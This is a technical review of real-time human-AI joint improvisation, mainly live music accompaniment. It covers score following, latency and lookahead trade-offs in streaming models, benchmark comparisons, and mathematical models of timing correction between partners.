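# Real-time joint improvisation as a testbed for AI that adapts to human partners

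## What joint improvisation is and what it asks of an AI partner

In joint improvisation, two or more partners make music, dance or play together live, without a script that fixes what each will do. Musicians do it when they jam, dancers when they move together without choreography, and actors in exercises that train them to respond to one another. For at least four decades, researchers have also tried to give one of the parts to a computer. The program must produce its part while the human is still producing theirs, and this causes most of the difficulty in building, training and judging such programs.

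Suppose a pianist plays a melody while an AI supplies the chords, and the two haven't agreed on a key. When the pianist plays an E, the AI has to choose a chord for the next note before it is played. A few bars later, the pianist moves the tune up a semitone to see what happens. The AI has to find the new key without stopping, while the pianist may already be adapting to the AI's chords. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, compare this to walking on stage to jam with a stranger. They call the AI's version a "cold start", in which the players don't know each other and share no context when the music begins.

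Most people use generative AI under easier conditions than joint improvisation. They type a request, wait, sometimes for minutes, and then keep the result or ask again. Demands differ even within music. In *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) point out that a program that turns lyrics into songs must coordinate words, singing and accompaniment across a whole song, whereas a program for performance must respond soon enough for a musician to act on what they hear. Performers also can't take back a bad chord once the audience has heard it.

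### Following a score

Computers accompanied live musicians well before they could improvise with them. They did so through score following, which *Score Following* (Orio, Lemouton and Schwarz, 2003) defines as synchronising a computer with a performer who plays a known score. Roger Dannenberg and Barry Vercoe introduced the technique independently in 1984. *A Neural Score Follower for Computer Accompaniment of Polyphonic Musical Instruments* (2025) traces the line of work that includes Dannenberg's paper, *An On-Line Algorithm for Real-Time Accompaniment* (1984). Dannenberg treated the task as matching two strings of symbols, one for the notes in the score and one for the notes the computer had detected so far. His program used dynamic programming, which builds the best overall match from the best partial ones, so a wrong note made the match slightly worse but did not make the program lose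 its place. The program then played the accompaniment the composer had written for that point in the score. The first version followed instruments that play one note at a time, such as the trumpet. Later versions handled chords, ran several matchers in parallel to cope with interruptions, and kept their place through trills and slides.

Even when the computer has the whole score, it must predict the soloist's timing rather than wait and react. *Music Plus One and Machine Learning* (Raphael, 2010) describes a computer-driven orchestra built for music students at Indiana University, where about 200 pianists competed to play the two piano concertos a year that the regular orchestras performed with student soloists. The program needs 30 to 90 milliseconds to detect a note, because a note must sound briefly before it can be identified. Always being that late would ruin the performance, so the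 program predicts when the next note will come, corrects the prediction as the soloist plays, and learns the soloist's timing over rehearsals.

An improviser's partner has no such score to follow. Dannenberg and Bernard Mont-Reynaud were already working on following improvisations in 1987, with a computer that followed only the outline of a piece, and George Lewis's *Voyager* also contributed musical material of its own. Score following remains an active field. *Matchmaker* (2025) is an open-source library for following pianists in real time, and Lee (2022), in *Musical Score Following and Audio Alignment*, counts improvisation among the field's challenges and leaves improvised performances to future work. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) distinguish score following from improvised accompaniment in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, a paper on an AI that plays chords under a live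 melody. A score follower has the full content of what the musician will play and must work out only when to play its own part, while an improvising partner must also work out what to play.

### Acting at the same moment

The two papers by Wu and colleagues share a formal model of the pianist's situation. It cuts time into short steps. In *ReaLJam* (2025), a system for jamming with the ReaLchords model, a step is a sixteenth note, which at 120 beats per minute lasts an eighth of a second. Call the pianist's note at step $t$ $x_t$ and the AI's chord $y_t$, and write $h_t$ for the shared history, meaning every note and chord the two have played before that step. Then

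$$P(x_t, y_t \mid h_t) = P(x_t \mid h_t)\,P(y_t \mid h_t).$$

The left side is the probability of a note and chord sounding together, given the history. The right side splits it into two factors because the players choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choice. Over a whole piece, their parts still depend heavily on each other, but only through the shared history. The AI's factor is its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next chord. The policy conditions on $h_t$ but not on $x_t$, the note its chord will have to fit.

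Suppose a pianist and an AI that plays chords improvise together for three steps, each as long as one melody note. At the first step the history is empty, and the AI stays silent while the pianist plays an E. At the second step the AI has only that E to go on, which would suit C major, A minor and E major, among other chords. It picks C major just as the pianist plays a G sharp, which clashes with the G in the chord. The AI could not have prevented this by listening more carefully, because the pianist had not yet played the G sharp when it chose. At the third step the history contains the E, the G sharp and the clash, so E major now looks like a much better choice. But the pianist has heard the clash too, and may drop to a G natural to fit the C major chord just as the AI leaves it. If so, they clash again. To avoid this, the AI has to anticipate both where the tune is going and how the pianist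 will respond to its last chord.

Neither paper trains its AI on the full problem. Both begin with accompaniment, a special case in which the chords have no effect on the melody. A recorded tune replaces the pianist, so the second miss in the example could not occur in training. The model also gives the AI more recent information than a real system would have, since a real system has to choose its chord before the last few steps have reached it. The model's history contains only notes, whereas two human players also see each other's hands, faces and posture.

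### Leading, taking initiative, taking over

An interaction is tightly coupled when each partner's next action depends, within about a second, on what the other is doing. Latency is the delay between a human action and the AI's audible or visible response. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) puts the latency that musicians will tolerate when controlling such a system at under 100 milliseconds.

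The leader is the partner whose actions shape what comes next, and the follower is the one who adjusts to them. In the accompaniment setting above, the melody always leads. Elsewhere the roles can alternate or disappear. The clearest measurements of this come from the mirror game, a theatre exercise that researchers have turned into an experiment. Two players face each other and move handles along parallel tracks, trying to make their motion synchronised and interesting. *Being in the zone* describes rounds in which one player has to imitate a designated leader and rounds with no leader at all. According to *Patterns of Joint Improvisation in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, the follower's path shows a jitter of small corrections around the leader's smooth one. Players spend most of the time in this leader–follower pattern, but occasionally both paths are smooth and stay close together.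 Musicians quoted in *Individuality and Togetherness in Joint Improvised Motion* describe such moments by saying that "the music played us". In *Design of a Virtual Player for Joint Improvisation with Humans*, Zhai, Alderisio and colleagues (2016) found that pairs who improvised without assigned roles were highly synchronised without a leader, and then modelled a virtual player that could take the place of one person.

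Initiative means introducing something the partner did not prompt, such as a new key or a new movement. It differs from leading in that the partner need not follow. An accompanist who plays an odd chord takes the initiative, but leads only if the soloist goes along with it. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes NOISA, a musical system that monitors how engaged a performer is and adds quiet, fitting melodies when engagement drops. The review, which covers 62 papers, suggests that such initiative can deepen a collaboration when it adapts to the context. It also links high user control to greater satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership, so a designer who wants both benefits has to balance the system's initiative against the user's control.

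Too much influence by the AI leads to takeover, in which its output largely determines the joint result and the human can only react or cannot redirect it. This can happen even when the AI proposes no notes of its own, as with Raphael's orchestra program. If the program reaches a meeting point before the soloist does, the soloist must struggle to regain control, in Raphael's words "perhaps feeling desperate and irrelevant". The program therefore reports a note only once it is sufficiently confident that the note has already begun, and does not report notes whose timing it cannot determine.

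### Music, dance and games

The same demands take different forms in the three settings.

| | Music | Dance | The mirror game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What partners must fit together | Notes, chords and rhythm | Movements of the whole body | Positions of two hands along a line |
| How fast | A choice every sixteenth note in *ReaLJam* | Continuously, with both partners moving at once | Continuously; researchers record positions 50 times a second |
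| Script or goal | None, or a chord sequence agreed beforehand | None; direction emerges as the partners move | No script and no winner, only the instruction to be synchronised and interesting |
| How success shows | Chords fit the tune, vary, and recover after a surprise | Movements answer the partner without only copying | Hands stay close together and move without jitter |

Dance is the hardest of the three to measure. *De-sync* describes the study of dance improvisation as still at an early stage, held back by the complexity of real dancing. It presents the mirror game as a way around this, because a computer can record all of the movement when it is limited to one dimension. Players are asked to make their movement both synchronized and interesting, but only synchrony is easy to compute. A virtual player that copied the human perfectly would get a perfect synchrony score, though nobody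 would call the result interesting. Many cooperative video games, by contrast, supply points and a goal, which makes success easy to count but narrows what a partner can usefully contribute.

### Why use it as a testbed

Joint improvisation combines several difficulties that researchers usually study separately. The AI has to respond on time, because a chord that would have been good is wrong if it comes half a second late. It also has to act without knowing what comes next. Many answers are acceptable, so it cannot succeed by memorising the correct one, and which answers are acceptable changes with every move its partner makes. The human partner notices almost at once when the AI stops adapting. If the pianist changes key and the AI's chords stay in the old one, the failure is obvious without a questionnaire. Singh and colleagues include mutual adaptation in their definition of working together,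 and it is hard to fake in live improvisation.

Art has low stakes and no single right answer, which raises doubts about improvisation as a testbed. A clumsy chord injures no one, and there may be no fact of the matter about whether it was clumsy. The low stakes are partly an advantage, because researchers can let an unreliable system fail repeatedly with real people and watch how they respond, which they could not responsibly do with a surgical robot. But a jam session doesn't show how people behave when the machine's mistakes have real consequences for them. Singh and colleagues limited their review to artistic tasks whose goals shift along the way and left out software development and academic writing. Whether findings from either group of tasks apply to the other is an empirical question.

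The lack of a right answer is the more serious difficulty for measurement. Kim and colleagues note that musicians often treat mistakes as openings for new ideas and changes of rhythm as cues to change style, so a program that "corrects" them may spoil the music. Still, some failures are clear. In the ReaLchords study, Wu and colleagues abruptly changed a melody's key halfway through and tracked how well the accompanying chords fitted it from then on. This test shows whether an accompanist recovers and how quickly, which matters in a partner, but it can't show which of two good accompaniments sounds better.

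### What people have built

Kim and colleagues provide the broadest survey of existing systems for live music, covering 184 of them. Four researchers began by choosing 34 key papers, which describe 36 systems. A keyword search of conferences in human-computer interaction, AI and computer music then returned 731 papers, of which the team kept 117. The remaining 31 systems came from YouTube, where the team looked at the first 20 results for phrases such as "AI jam session". To qualify, a system had to operate in real time, contribute to a shared musical outcome, and either learn from data or behave non-deterministically.

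Kim and colleagues class 60% of these systems as reactive, meaning that the user starts something and the system reinforces or extends it. Another 37%, including the marimba-playing robot Shimon, are mixed-initiative and alternate between responding and proposing. Only 3% are proactive, taking the lead with material that may depart from what the human is doing. Just 5% of the systems use strict turn-taking, in which the partners never overlap, so playing at the same time is the norm in live music.

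Most live music agents (64%) keep their parameters fixed after training. A quarter adjust to a user's data before the performance, 11% update themselves during it, and 3% keep changing over the longer term (one system can fall into more than one group). The 64% figure is a poor guide to how responsive the systems are, because a system with fixed parameters can still follow a pianist into a new key. Its next chord depends on the recent history, as in the formal model above. But it cannot learn from the session how that particular pianist plays.

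The survey has other, more ordinary limits that matter when quoting it. Two people coded only about a tenth of the systems, agreeing on roughly 90% of the codes, and a single author coded each of the rest. The percentages also have different bases. For example, the 70% figure for concern about devaluing human musicians means seven of the ten systems that come with any discussion of economic consequences. Non-English publications and commercial tools are probably underrepresented. Each design counts equally, whether it is a forgotten prototype or a program that musicians use every week. The counts therefore show where designers have put their effort, but not which designs play well or whether proactive systems are rare because musicians dislike them or because they are hard to build.

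In an earlier survey, *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI*, Rezwana and Maher (2022) proposed a framework for classifying systems in which a human and an AI create something together. COFI describes how the collaborators interact with each other: whether they act in parallel or in turns, whether they share one task or divide it, whether initiative is planned or spontaneous, whether the AI mimics the human, and through what channels the two communicate. It also describes how they interact with the shared product, such as whether the AI adds new material or refines what is there, and how closely its contributions resemble the human's. Rezwana and Maher applied COFI to 92 systems for drawing, writing, game design, music and other arts, and found that 89.1% take turns and 10.9% work in parallel, almost the reverse of Kim and colleagues' later result. The results differ because of the choice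 of sample. Kim and colleagues included only real-time music systems, while in most of the systems Rezwana and Maher collected, the user finishes a step and then waits.

Rezwana and Maher grouped the 92 systems by similarity. The largest cluster, with 67 systems, contains programs that generate material to please the user, in planned turns. Another 16 also evaluate the user's work, as an adviser would. Only nine formed an improvising cluster, in which both partners work on the same task at once and take the initiative spontaneously; they give LuminAI, a virtual dance partner, as an example. In 95.7% of the 92 systems, the AI picks up nothing from the user's gaze, face or posture, and in 82.6% it can communicate with the user only through the work itself. This may be a minor inconvenience with a drawing program that takes turns, since the user can study the AI's last move for as long as they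 like, but a pianist in a jam session has to answer the AI's last chord while the next one is already on its way.

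## Acting in time: playing ahead of delay and correcting toward the partner

A live AI accompanist has to choose its chords before it receives the pianist's last few notes. It also has to keep time with a person whose beat drifts, partly in response to the AI's own. Faster computers help more with the first task than with the second, where the AI can fail by adapting too much or not at all.

### How far ahead to play

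Delay builds up along the whole path from the musician's sound to the AI's. The audio interface collects sound in short blocks, the model computes, and a decoder turns the result back into audio. A distant server adds the time the network takes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment*, describe an accompanist working under such delay with two quantities. Future visibility, $t_f$, is how far the latest input the AI has heard lies before (negative) or after (positive) the moment it is generating for. Chunk length, $k$, is the duration of the stretch of output the AI produces in one computation. The model draws each chunk from the distribution

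$$p_\theta\big(y(t:t+k) \mid y(1:t),\; x(1:t+t_f)\big),$$

where $x$ is the musician's audio, $y$ is the accompaniment and $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters. If $t_f$ is −1 second, the accompaniment for this instant rests on a recording of the musician that broke off a second ago. A positive $t_f$ gives the model a glimpse of what the musician is about to play, which is possible with a recording but not with a live player. In this scheme, ReaLchords has $t_f = 0$ and a chunk of one step.

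A live system has to meet two conditions:

$$|t_f| \ge \tau_{\text{sys}} + \tau_{\text{jitter}}, \qquad t_{\text{gen}}(k) \le k.$$

The system must play far enough ahead to cover its latency, $\tau_{\text{sys}}$, plus a margin, $\tau_{\text{jitter}}$, for when latency is longer than usual. It must also generate each chunk in no more time than the chunk takes to play, or playback will run out of music.

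Suppose the latency is 200 ms and the margin 50 ms. The AI then has to play 250 ms ahead, which is two sixteenth notes at 120 beats per minute, where each lasts 125 ms. When it chooses the chord for step 10, it has received the melody only to the end of step 7, whereas in the formal model of the previous section it would also have steps 8 and 9. At 180 beats per minute, the same delay equals three sixteenth notes. To handle the delay, *ReaLJam* drafts chords ahead and keeps them in a buffer.

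A longer chunk gives the AI more time to compute but can delay its response to the pianist. With a chunk of one sixteenth note, the AI has 125 ms to compute each chunk. A chunk of a whole beat allows 500 ms, but the AI can take in new information only when it starts a new chunk. If the pianist changes key just after a chunk has begun, the accompaniment stays in the old key until the next one. In general, a surprise affects the output after a time between $|t_f|$ and $|t_f| + k$, here between 250 and 750 ms. Computing time also counts toward latency, so a model that uses the whole 500 ms has to play further ahead. Modrzejewski and colleagues are right to separate the speed of generation from the speed of response, because a program that generates music faster than it plays may still respond too late for anyone to play with it.

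### What playing ahead costs

To measure the effect of $t_f$ and $k$, Wu and colleagues trained a series of models that differed only in these two settings. They used Slakh2100, 145 hours of multi-track music rendered from note files with software instruments. For each example, they chose one instrument as the part to generate and mixed a random selection of the others as the input. They then generated accompaniments for 1,024 ten-second test clips and scored them with COCOLA, a neural network trained to rate how well a part fits a mix in harmony and rhythm. For comparison, they also scored the real part and a part taken at random from elsewhere. The results for the shortest chunk, 20 ms, were as follows.

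| Accompaniment | Coherence score | Position between random (0%) and real (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | 47.94 | 0% |
| Model with $t_f$ = −1 s | 50.25 | 17% |
| Model with $t_f$ = −0.1 s | 50.78 | 21% |
| Model with $t_f$ = 0 | 52.26 | 32% |
| Model with $t_f$ = +0.1 s | 55.02 | 53% |
| Real part | 61.27 | 100% |

Most of the gain comes between −0.1 and +0.1 seconds. A model with 100 ms of future input can detect a beat instead of predicting it, but a live accompanist never has that input.

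Even the 17% at −1 second overstates how much the model responded to the other instruments. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with each input replaced by a random one from another clip. For models with a $t_f$ of −0.2 seconds or lower, the scores barely changed, so these models would have played much the same thing whoever was playing with them. They relied on their own previous output and on the label naming their instrument. A likely reason is that frames are only 20 ms apart, and what an instrument was playing 20 ms ago predicts its next frame far better than an older recording of the other instruments does. Training that rewards only next-frame prediction therefore does little to make the model use its partners' audio. When $t_f$ was negative, longer chunks worsened the results because more of each chunk came after the latest input the model had received.

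A listening test supported the same conclusion, but less strongly than the paper's wording suggests. Twenty-four people heard pairs of accompaniments without knowing their origin and chose the one they preferred. They reliably preferred the model with $t_f = 0$ to the −1 second model. The −1 second model also won fewer comparisons than random pairing, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that this kind of training does perceptible harm, but that difference was not statistically significant. Listeners did not reliably prefer the $t_f = 0$ model to random pairing either. All the models in the test were trained on an earlier version of the data, in which a fault gave every example the full mix of other instruments as input. This made the task easier, because the full mix contains more information about the missing part. The corrected paper of November 2026, from which the scores above come,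 reports the same overall pattern in both versions.

Researchers disagree about whether playing ahead inherently does this much harm. *LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the harm to how models are trained. Its accompanist learns from a second network, a discriminator, which compares whole passages of about 12 seconds with real ones. Frame-by-frame training penalises a note that arrives slightly early, but this method penalises it little as long as the passage holds together. The generator also never takes its own earlier output as input, which removes exposure bias, the failure that comes from training only on correct examples.

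On Pasini and colleagues' version of the Slakh2100 test, LiveBand scored 65.11 for coherence when playing about 0.1 seconds ahead and 64.30 when playing one second ahead, compared with 65.18 for the real parts. Wu and colleagues' model scored 59.74 with no lead and 54.37 with a one-second lead. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table above because the inputs differ. In 19 completed listening sessions, people rated from 1 to 5 how well each part fitted the mix. LiveBand averaged 3.4, the real parts 4.1, and Wu and colleagues' model 2.2, the same as deliberately mismatched parts. The comparison dates from June 2026, before the data correction, so Wu and colleagues' model may have trained on the faulty mixes. That could account for some of the gap between the models, but it is unlikely to explain why LiveBand's score fell so little when its lead grew from 0.1 seconds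 to one second.

The result suggests that a model can still fit a recorded song when it is missing a second of input. When a song keeps its tempo and repeats its chords, much of the next second is predictable. It is harder to accompany a pianist who moves the tune up a semitone to see what happens. Training can't remove all of that difficulty, because an accompanist that plays a second ahead will be in the wrong key for at least a second.

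### What current systems reach

LiveBand works in frames of 93 ms and plays one frame ahead. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, it generates and decodes a frame in 44 ms on average, about half the time available. A sound at the end of an input frame can affect the output after 93 ms, and one at the start after 186 ms. The 93 ms must also cover the delay from microphones and loudspeakers. Pasini and colleagues timed the computation and tested the music on recordings, so they showed that the system is fast enough to play with a person but did not measure how well it does so.

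Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over repeated passes, have to play much further ahead. *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance* (Karchkhadze and Dubnov, 2026) connects one to Max/MSP, a program that many musicians use on stage. The model generates bass, drums, guitar or piano in 1.5-second chunks, computing each chunk while the previous one plays. In the most frequent arrangement, the musician's computer was in San Diego and the model was in Paris. A full cycle took 981 ms, including 377 ms for the internet connection. Karchkhadze and Dubnov then trained a faster version that needs two passes instead of ten, which cut the cycle to 589 ms. On a laptop in the same room as the musician, the faster version took 331 ms.

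Both versions meet the throughput condition at 1.5 seconds. When Karchkhadze and Dubnov halved the chunk to 750 ms, the original no longer met the condition, because its cycle still took 889 ms. Shorter chunks take less time to send and decode, but the main computation takes 532 ms whatever the chunk length. With 1.5-second chunks, the newest input a chunk is based on is 1.5 seconds old when the chunk starts to play and 3 seconds old when it ends, or six beats at 120 beats per minute. The further ahead the models played, the lower their coherence and rhythm scores were, and the faster version's rhythm score came close to that of random pairing.

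Other models respond to a person in real time but don't accompany them. *Live Music Models* (Caillon, McWilliams et al., 2025) introduced Magenta RealTime, which streams music continuously while a user steers its style with text or audio prompts. It worked in 2-second chunks and took about 3 seconds to respond to a new instruction. Its successor, Magenta RealTime 2, which Google's Magenta team released in June 2026, works in 40 ms frames, responds in about 200 ms and runs on a MacBook. It also accepts MIDI, the signal that electronic keyboards send, so a user can choose its notes. Most of the 200 ms comes from decoding and input and output buffers, which shorter frames would not remove.

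A model that accompanies a musician has different timing requirements from one that a user steers. A user who steers gives an instruction and hears the music change. Nothing they play has to fit the sound at the same instant, so the model doesn't need to predict them, and a short delay only makes it slow to respond. The same delay puts an accompanying model out of time unless it plays ahead. Magenta RealTime 2's 200 ms is a response time, while LiveBand's 93 ms is how far ahead it plays of the musician it is trying to match, so these figures don't show which system is faster.

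The design of Magenta RealTime 2 shows where a 200 ms delay begins to matter even for steering. Kim and colleagues report that musicians tolerate half that delay when controlling a live system. The Magenta team trained the model to respond to individual drum hits, found that nobody could usefully play drums through such a delay, and kept the signal only as a switch that turns drums on or off. For other instruments, the model has a mode called Auto-Strum, in which the player holds down notes and the model controls when they are struck, making the delay less noticeable. The team lists live audio input, which would let the model jam with another instrument, as future work.

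### Two players who correct each other

Playing 250 ms ahead is only useful if the AI can predict where the beat will fall 250 ms later. This is easy with a metronome, but a human partner's beat depends on how they react to the AI. The simplest useful model of this reaction comes from experiments in which people tap a finger along with a sound.

Let $h_n$ and $m_n$ be the times of the human's and the machine's $n$th beats. Their asynchrony is $A_n = h_n - m_n$, which is positive when the human is late. Both players intend to leave an interval $T$ before the next beat, and each also removes a fraction of the last asynchrony. This fraction is the player's correction strength, $a_h$ for the human and $a_m$ for the machine. If the human was late, they shorten their next interval and the machine lengthens its own:

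$$h_{n+1} = h_n + T - a_h A_n, \qquad m_{n+1} = m_n + T + a_m A_n.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$A_{n+1} = (1 - a_h - a_m)\,A_n.$$

How the asynchrony changes depends only on the combined strength, $a_h + a_m$. Suppose the human comes in 40 ms late. The asynchronies on the next beats are then as follows, with negative numbers when the human is early.

| Combined strength | First beat | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
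|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 ms | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 40 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 40 ms | −24 | 14.4 | −8.6 | 5.2 |
| 2.2 | 40 ms | −48 | 57.6 | −69.1 | 82.9 |

The asynchrony between the players dies out only when the combined strength of their corrections is between 0 and 2. At 0.5 the gap closes smoothly, and at 1 it closes at once. At 1.6 the players overshoot and switch between leading and lagging on every beat, though by less each time. At 2.2 each correction widens the gap.

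If the machine does not correct its timing, the equation reduces to $A_{n+1} = (1 - a_h)A_n$, and the gap closes only if the human corrects. In general, the human's corrections over all later beats add up to $a_h/(a_h + a_m)$ of the original asynchrony, so the player who corrects less has more influence over where the beat falls. With an asynchrony of 40 ms, each player moves 20 ms if both correct equally, and the human moves all 40 if the machine does not correct.

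Two players can also overcorrect. A correction strength of 1 is ideal for a player following a metronome, since every error disappears on the next beat. But when two such players follow each other, their combined strength is 2. If they are 40 ms apart, the late one hurries by 40 ms and the early one waits by 40 ms, so they switch places, and they keep switching on every beat. A designer therefore can't judge whether a machine's correction strength is suitable without knowing how strongly its partner corrects.

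Real beats also vary at random. If each beat adds a fresh random error with variance $\sigma^2$ to the asynchrony, its long-run variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(a_h + a_m)(2 - a_h - a_m)},$$

which is smallest when the combined strength is 1. At 0.5, the typical asynchrony is about 15% larger than at the optimum, and at 1.6 it is 25% larger. At 0.1 it is more than twice as large, because small errors pile up faster than the players remove them. Some of the randomness comes from the hand and not from the player's internal clock, and correcting for a clumsy finger movement only passes the error on to the next beat. Allowing for this brings the optimum down to about 0.9.

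### How people behave with adaptive partners

Repp and Keller tested the model in *Sensorimotor synchronization with adaptively timed sequences* (2008), using a virtual partner, a programmed co-player whose adaptiveness the experimenter can set. Six musically trained people, including Repp, tapped along with tones 500 ms apart, while the computer shifted each tone by a chosen fraction of the last asynchrony. In one experiment, the fraction ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In another, it was negative, so each tone moved away from the tapper, who had to correct by more than the computer undid.

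People kept their own correction strength, $a_h$, roughly constant when the computer was cooperative but changed it when the computer was uncooperative. Repp and Keller's simulations of the cooperative experiment gave the human a strength between 0.3 and 0.6. To simulate the uncooperative experiment, they had to raise the human's strength as the computer's fell further below zero. A designer can therefore set a machine's strength to supply the correction that a typical human lacks, but a badly tuned machine may change how strongly its partner corrects.

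A typical tapper has a correction strength of about 0.5, so the model predicts that a moderately adaptive machine should help. *Basic Timing Abilities Stay Intact in Patients with Musician's Dystonia* used an adaptive metronome at strengths of 0.3, which earlier work had found to improve people's synchrony, and 0.7. Added to a human's 0.5, these give totals of 0.8 and 1.2. In the simplest version of the model, the optimal total is 1, so both settings should work equally well. With an optimum of 0.9, the gentler metronome should work better. The benefit at 0.3 is therefore consistent with the model, but it doesn't test the more interesting prediction that stronger correction will eventually do harm.

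Pairs of people correct toward each other even without a computer. *Effects of a partner's tap intervals on an individual's timing control increase* describes an experiment in which two people matched a metronome at one of three tempi and then kept tapping the beat after it stopped. When they could hear each other, each person's tap interval tracked the other's previous one. According to the paper, correction toward a metronome grows stronger at slower tempi, for beats between 400 and 1,200 ms apart. A machine whose correction strength complements a human's in a fast tune may therefore overshoot in a slow one.

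In larger groups, each player should correct less strongly toward each of the others. Wing, Endo and colleagues (2014) showed in *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization* that if all $N$ players correct equally toward one another, the group stays together only when the correction strength is between 0 and $2/N$, and plays most tightly at $1/N$. The best strength is therefore 0.5 for each player in a duo, and 0.25 toward each of the other three players in a quartet. They then recorded two professional string quartets, each playing a Haydn passage 15 times. All four parts have the same rhythm for nearly all of the passage's 48 notes, and the players varied their phrasing between performances in ways they had not rehearsed.

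On average, both quartets came close to the optimum of 0.25. In one, the first violinist adjusted less to the others than they did to her, while in the other, the first violinist corrected as much as the rest. Both arrangements worked, at least for those two ensembles, and the mathematics of staying together does not require either. By the reasoning behind the 0.25 optimum, an AI joining three musicians should correct toward each of them about half as strongly as it would toward its partner in a duo.

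Armstrong, Hung and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Piano Accompaniment Model Trained on and Evaluated According to Human Ensemble*, tried the idea on real music. Their program represents the beat with coupled oscillators, each pulled toward another by an amount that depends on the sine of the gap between them. The pull is nearly proportional to the gap when the gap is small, as in the linear model, and levels off as the gap grows. Each time the pianist plays a note, the program updates its forecast of the coming beats and reschedules its queued notes. Armstrong and colleagues set the strength of the pull and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds by fitting the program to 120 recordings of 20 people doing the same task.

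Twelve people then played 80 short duets with a partner they couldn't see, which was either the program or one of the experimenters. The average gap between notes meant to sound together was smaller with the program in all three pieces: 66 ms against 87 ms, 42 ms against 51 ms, and 25 ms against 48 ms. These averages leave out trials in which the computer lagged badly, so they describe the program when it was running well, and individual trials varied widely. The players guessed their partner correctly 59% of the time, but only a third of the time for the third piece, in which the partner played a slow melody over the human's running notes. The program knew every note in advance, so the experiment tested only its timing.

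For a later version, described in *Real-time piano accompaniment system performing with itself*, Armstrong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two AI pianists play together. Each adjusted its tempo with no information about whether the incoming notes came from a person or a machine. The researchers varied the agents' starting tempi and reactivities. According to the linear model, reactivities that work well with a steady player should produce oscillation when both agents have them. A human partner would obscure this effect by adapting.

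### When the tempo itself changes

The equations so far give both players the same interval $T$, but improvisers speed up and slow down. Suppose the pianist moves from 120 to 125 beats per minute, shortening the beat from 500 to 480 ms, while the machine's own interval stays at 500. The pianist gains 20 ms on every beat, so the equation becomes

$$A_{n+1} = (1 - a_h - a_m)\,A_n - 20.$$

With a combined strength of 0.5, the asynchrony settles at −40 ms. The machine then plays at the right average tempo but stays 40 ms behind. Correcting each beat can't remove this lag, because the machine corrects only when there is an asynchrony.

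*The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* therefore adds a second correction, which changes the interval itself. With $\alpha$ for the first kind and $\beta$ for the second, the machine's rule is

$$m_{n+1} = m_n + T_n + (\alpha + \beta)A_n, \qquad T_{n+1} = T_n + \beta A_n.$$

The $\alpha$ part moves one beat without changing the tempo. The $\beta$ part carries over into every later beat, so the machine's interval keeps shrinking until it matches the pianist's and the asynchrony disappears.

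This makes the machine better at following its partner but worse at holding the tempo. When Repp and Keller gave their computer the second kind of correction, two of the six participants let the tempo drift, mostly toward slower beats, and the researchers excluded those two participants' data from those experiments. The two may have missed the instruction to hold the tempo, but that would hardly have mattered with a metronome. If a machine adopts any tempo it detects, the human has to keep the tempo steady, and a random slowing can become a lasting one. An accompanist therefore needs to resist some tempo changes, which is hard to design because a change it should resist and one it should adopt can look the same for the first few beats.

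### Correcting late

Latency affects timing correction as well as the notes themselves. Suppose two players correct equally, and each hears the other 50 ms late, as they might over a network. When they are exactly together, each hears the other as dragging, so both wait. With a correction strength of 0.25 each, both add 12.5 ms to every beat, and the tempo falls from 120 beats per minute to about 117. If they also adapt their intervals, the tempo keeps falling with each beat. Wu and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Chris Chafe and others, on time delay and ensemble accuracy, to support the point that playing together is sensitive to communication delay. In the model, a machine can compensate for a constant delay by measuring it, subtracting it from the arrival times of the notes it hears, and sending its own notes early by the same amount.

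Experimenters also have to deal with delay. Equipment like Repp and Keller's takes about 30 ms to register a tap and produce a tone, a large error when the asynchronies being studied are about that long. *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)* (Fink, Alexander and Janata, 2022) describes an adaptive metronome for several people, built with small circuit boards that respond to taps with negligible delay.

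Subtracting a known delay doesn't give the machine fresher information. If it has to commit each beat before it has heard the previous one, it corrects an error that is one beat out of date:

$$A_{n+1} = (1 - a_h)\,A_n - a_m A_{n-1}.$$

Suppose the human doesn't correct and the machine has a correction strength of 0.8. Without lag, an asynchrony of 40 ms falls to 8 ms and then to 1.6 ms. If the corrections arrive one beat late, it goes from 40 ms to 40, 8, −24 and −30 ms, because the machine keeps correcting an error it has already corrected. With late corrections, the asynchrony grows at any strength above 1, whereas prompt corrections remain stable up to 2. An accompanist that plays 250 ms ahead at 120 beats per minute avoids this problem because it receives each beat in time to adjust the next. At the same tempo, a diffusion system working with input 1.5 to 3 seconds old is three to six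 beats behind, so it can't usefully correct individual beats and has to rely on the tempo staying steady.

### Where the linear model stops

The model describes small errors around a steady beat, and it fits tapping experiments best when the errors stay within about 10% of the interval between beats. People correct a smaller fraction of larger errors. Repp and Keller's computer ignored any asynchrony larger than a quarter of the interval. That rule is sensible in a tapping experiment but risky in a jam, where a large gap might mean that the pianist has skipped a beat on purpose.

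Correction strength is also hard to measure. *Quantifying phase correction in sensorimotor synchronization* (2012) compares estimates obtained with a regular metronome, a metronome with sudden shifts and an adaptive metronome, at tempi from 400 to 1,300 ms per beat. Wing and colleagues note that different methods have given somewhat different values for the same quantity. A system designed to complement a pianist's correction has to estimate it during the performance, from far fewer beats than a laboratory collects.

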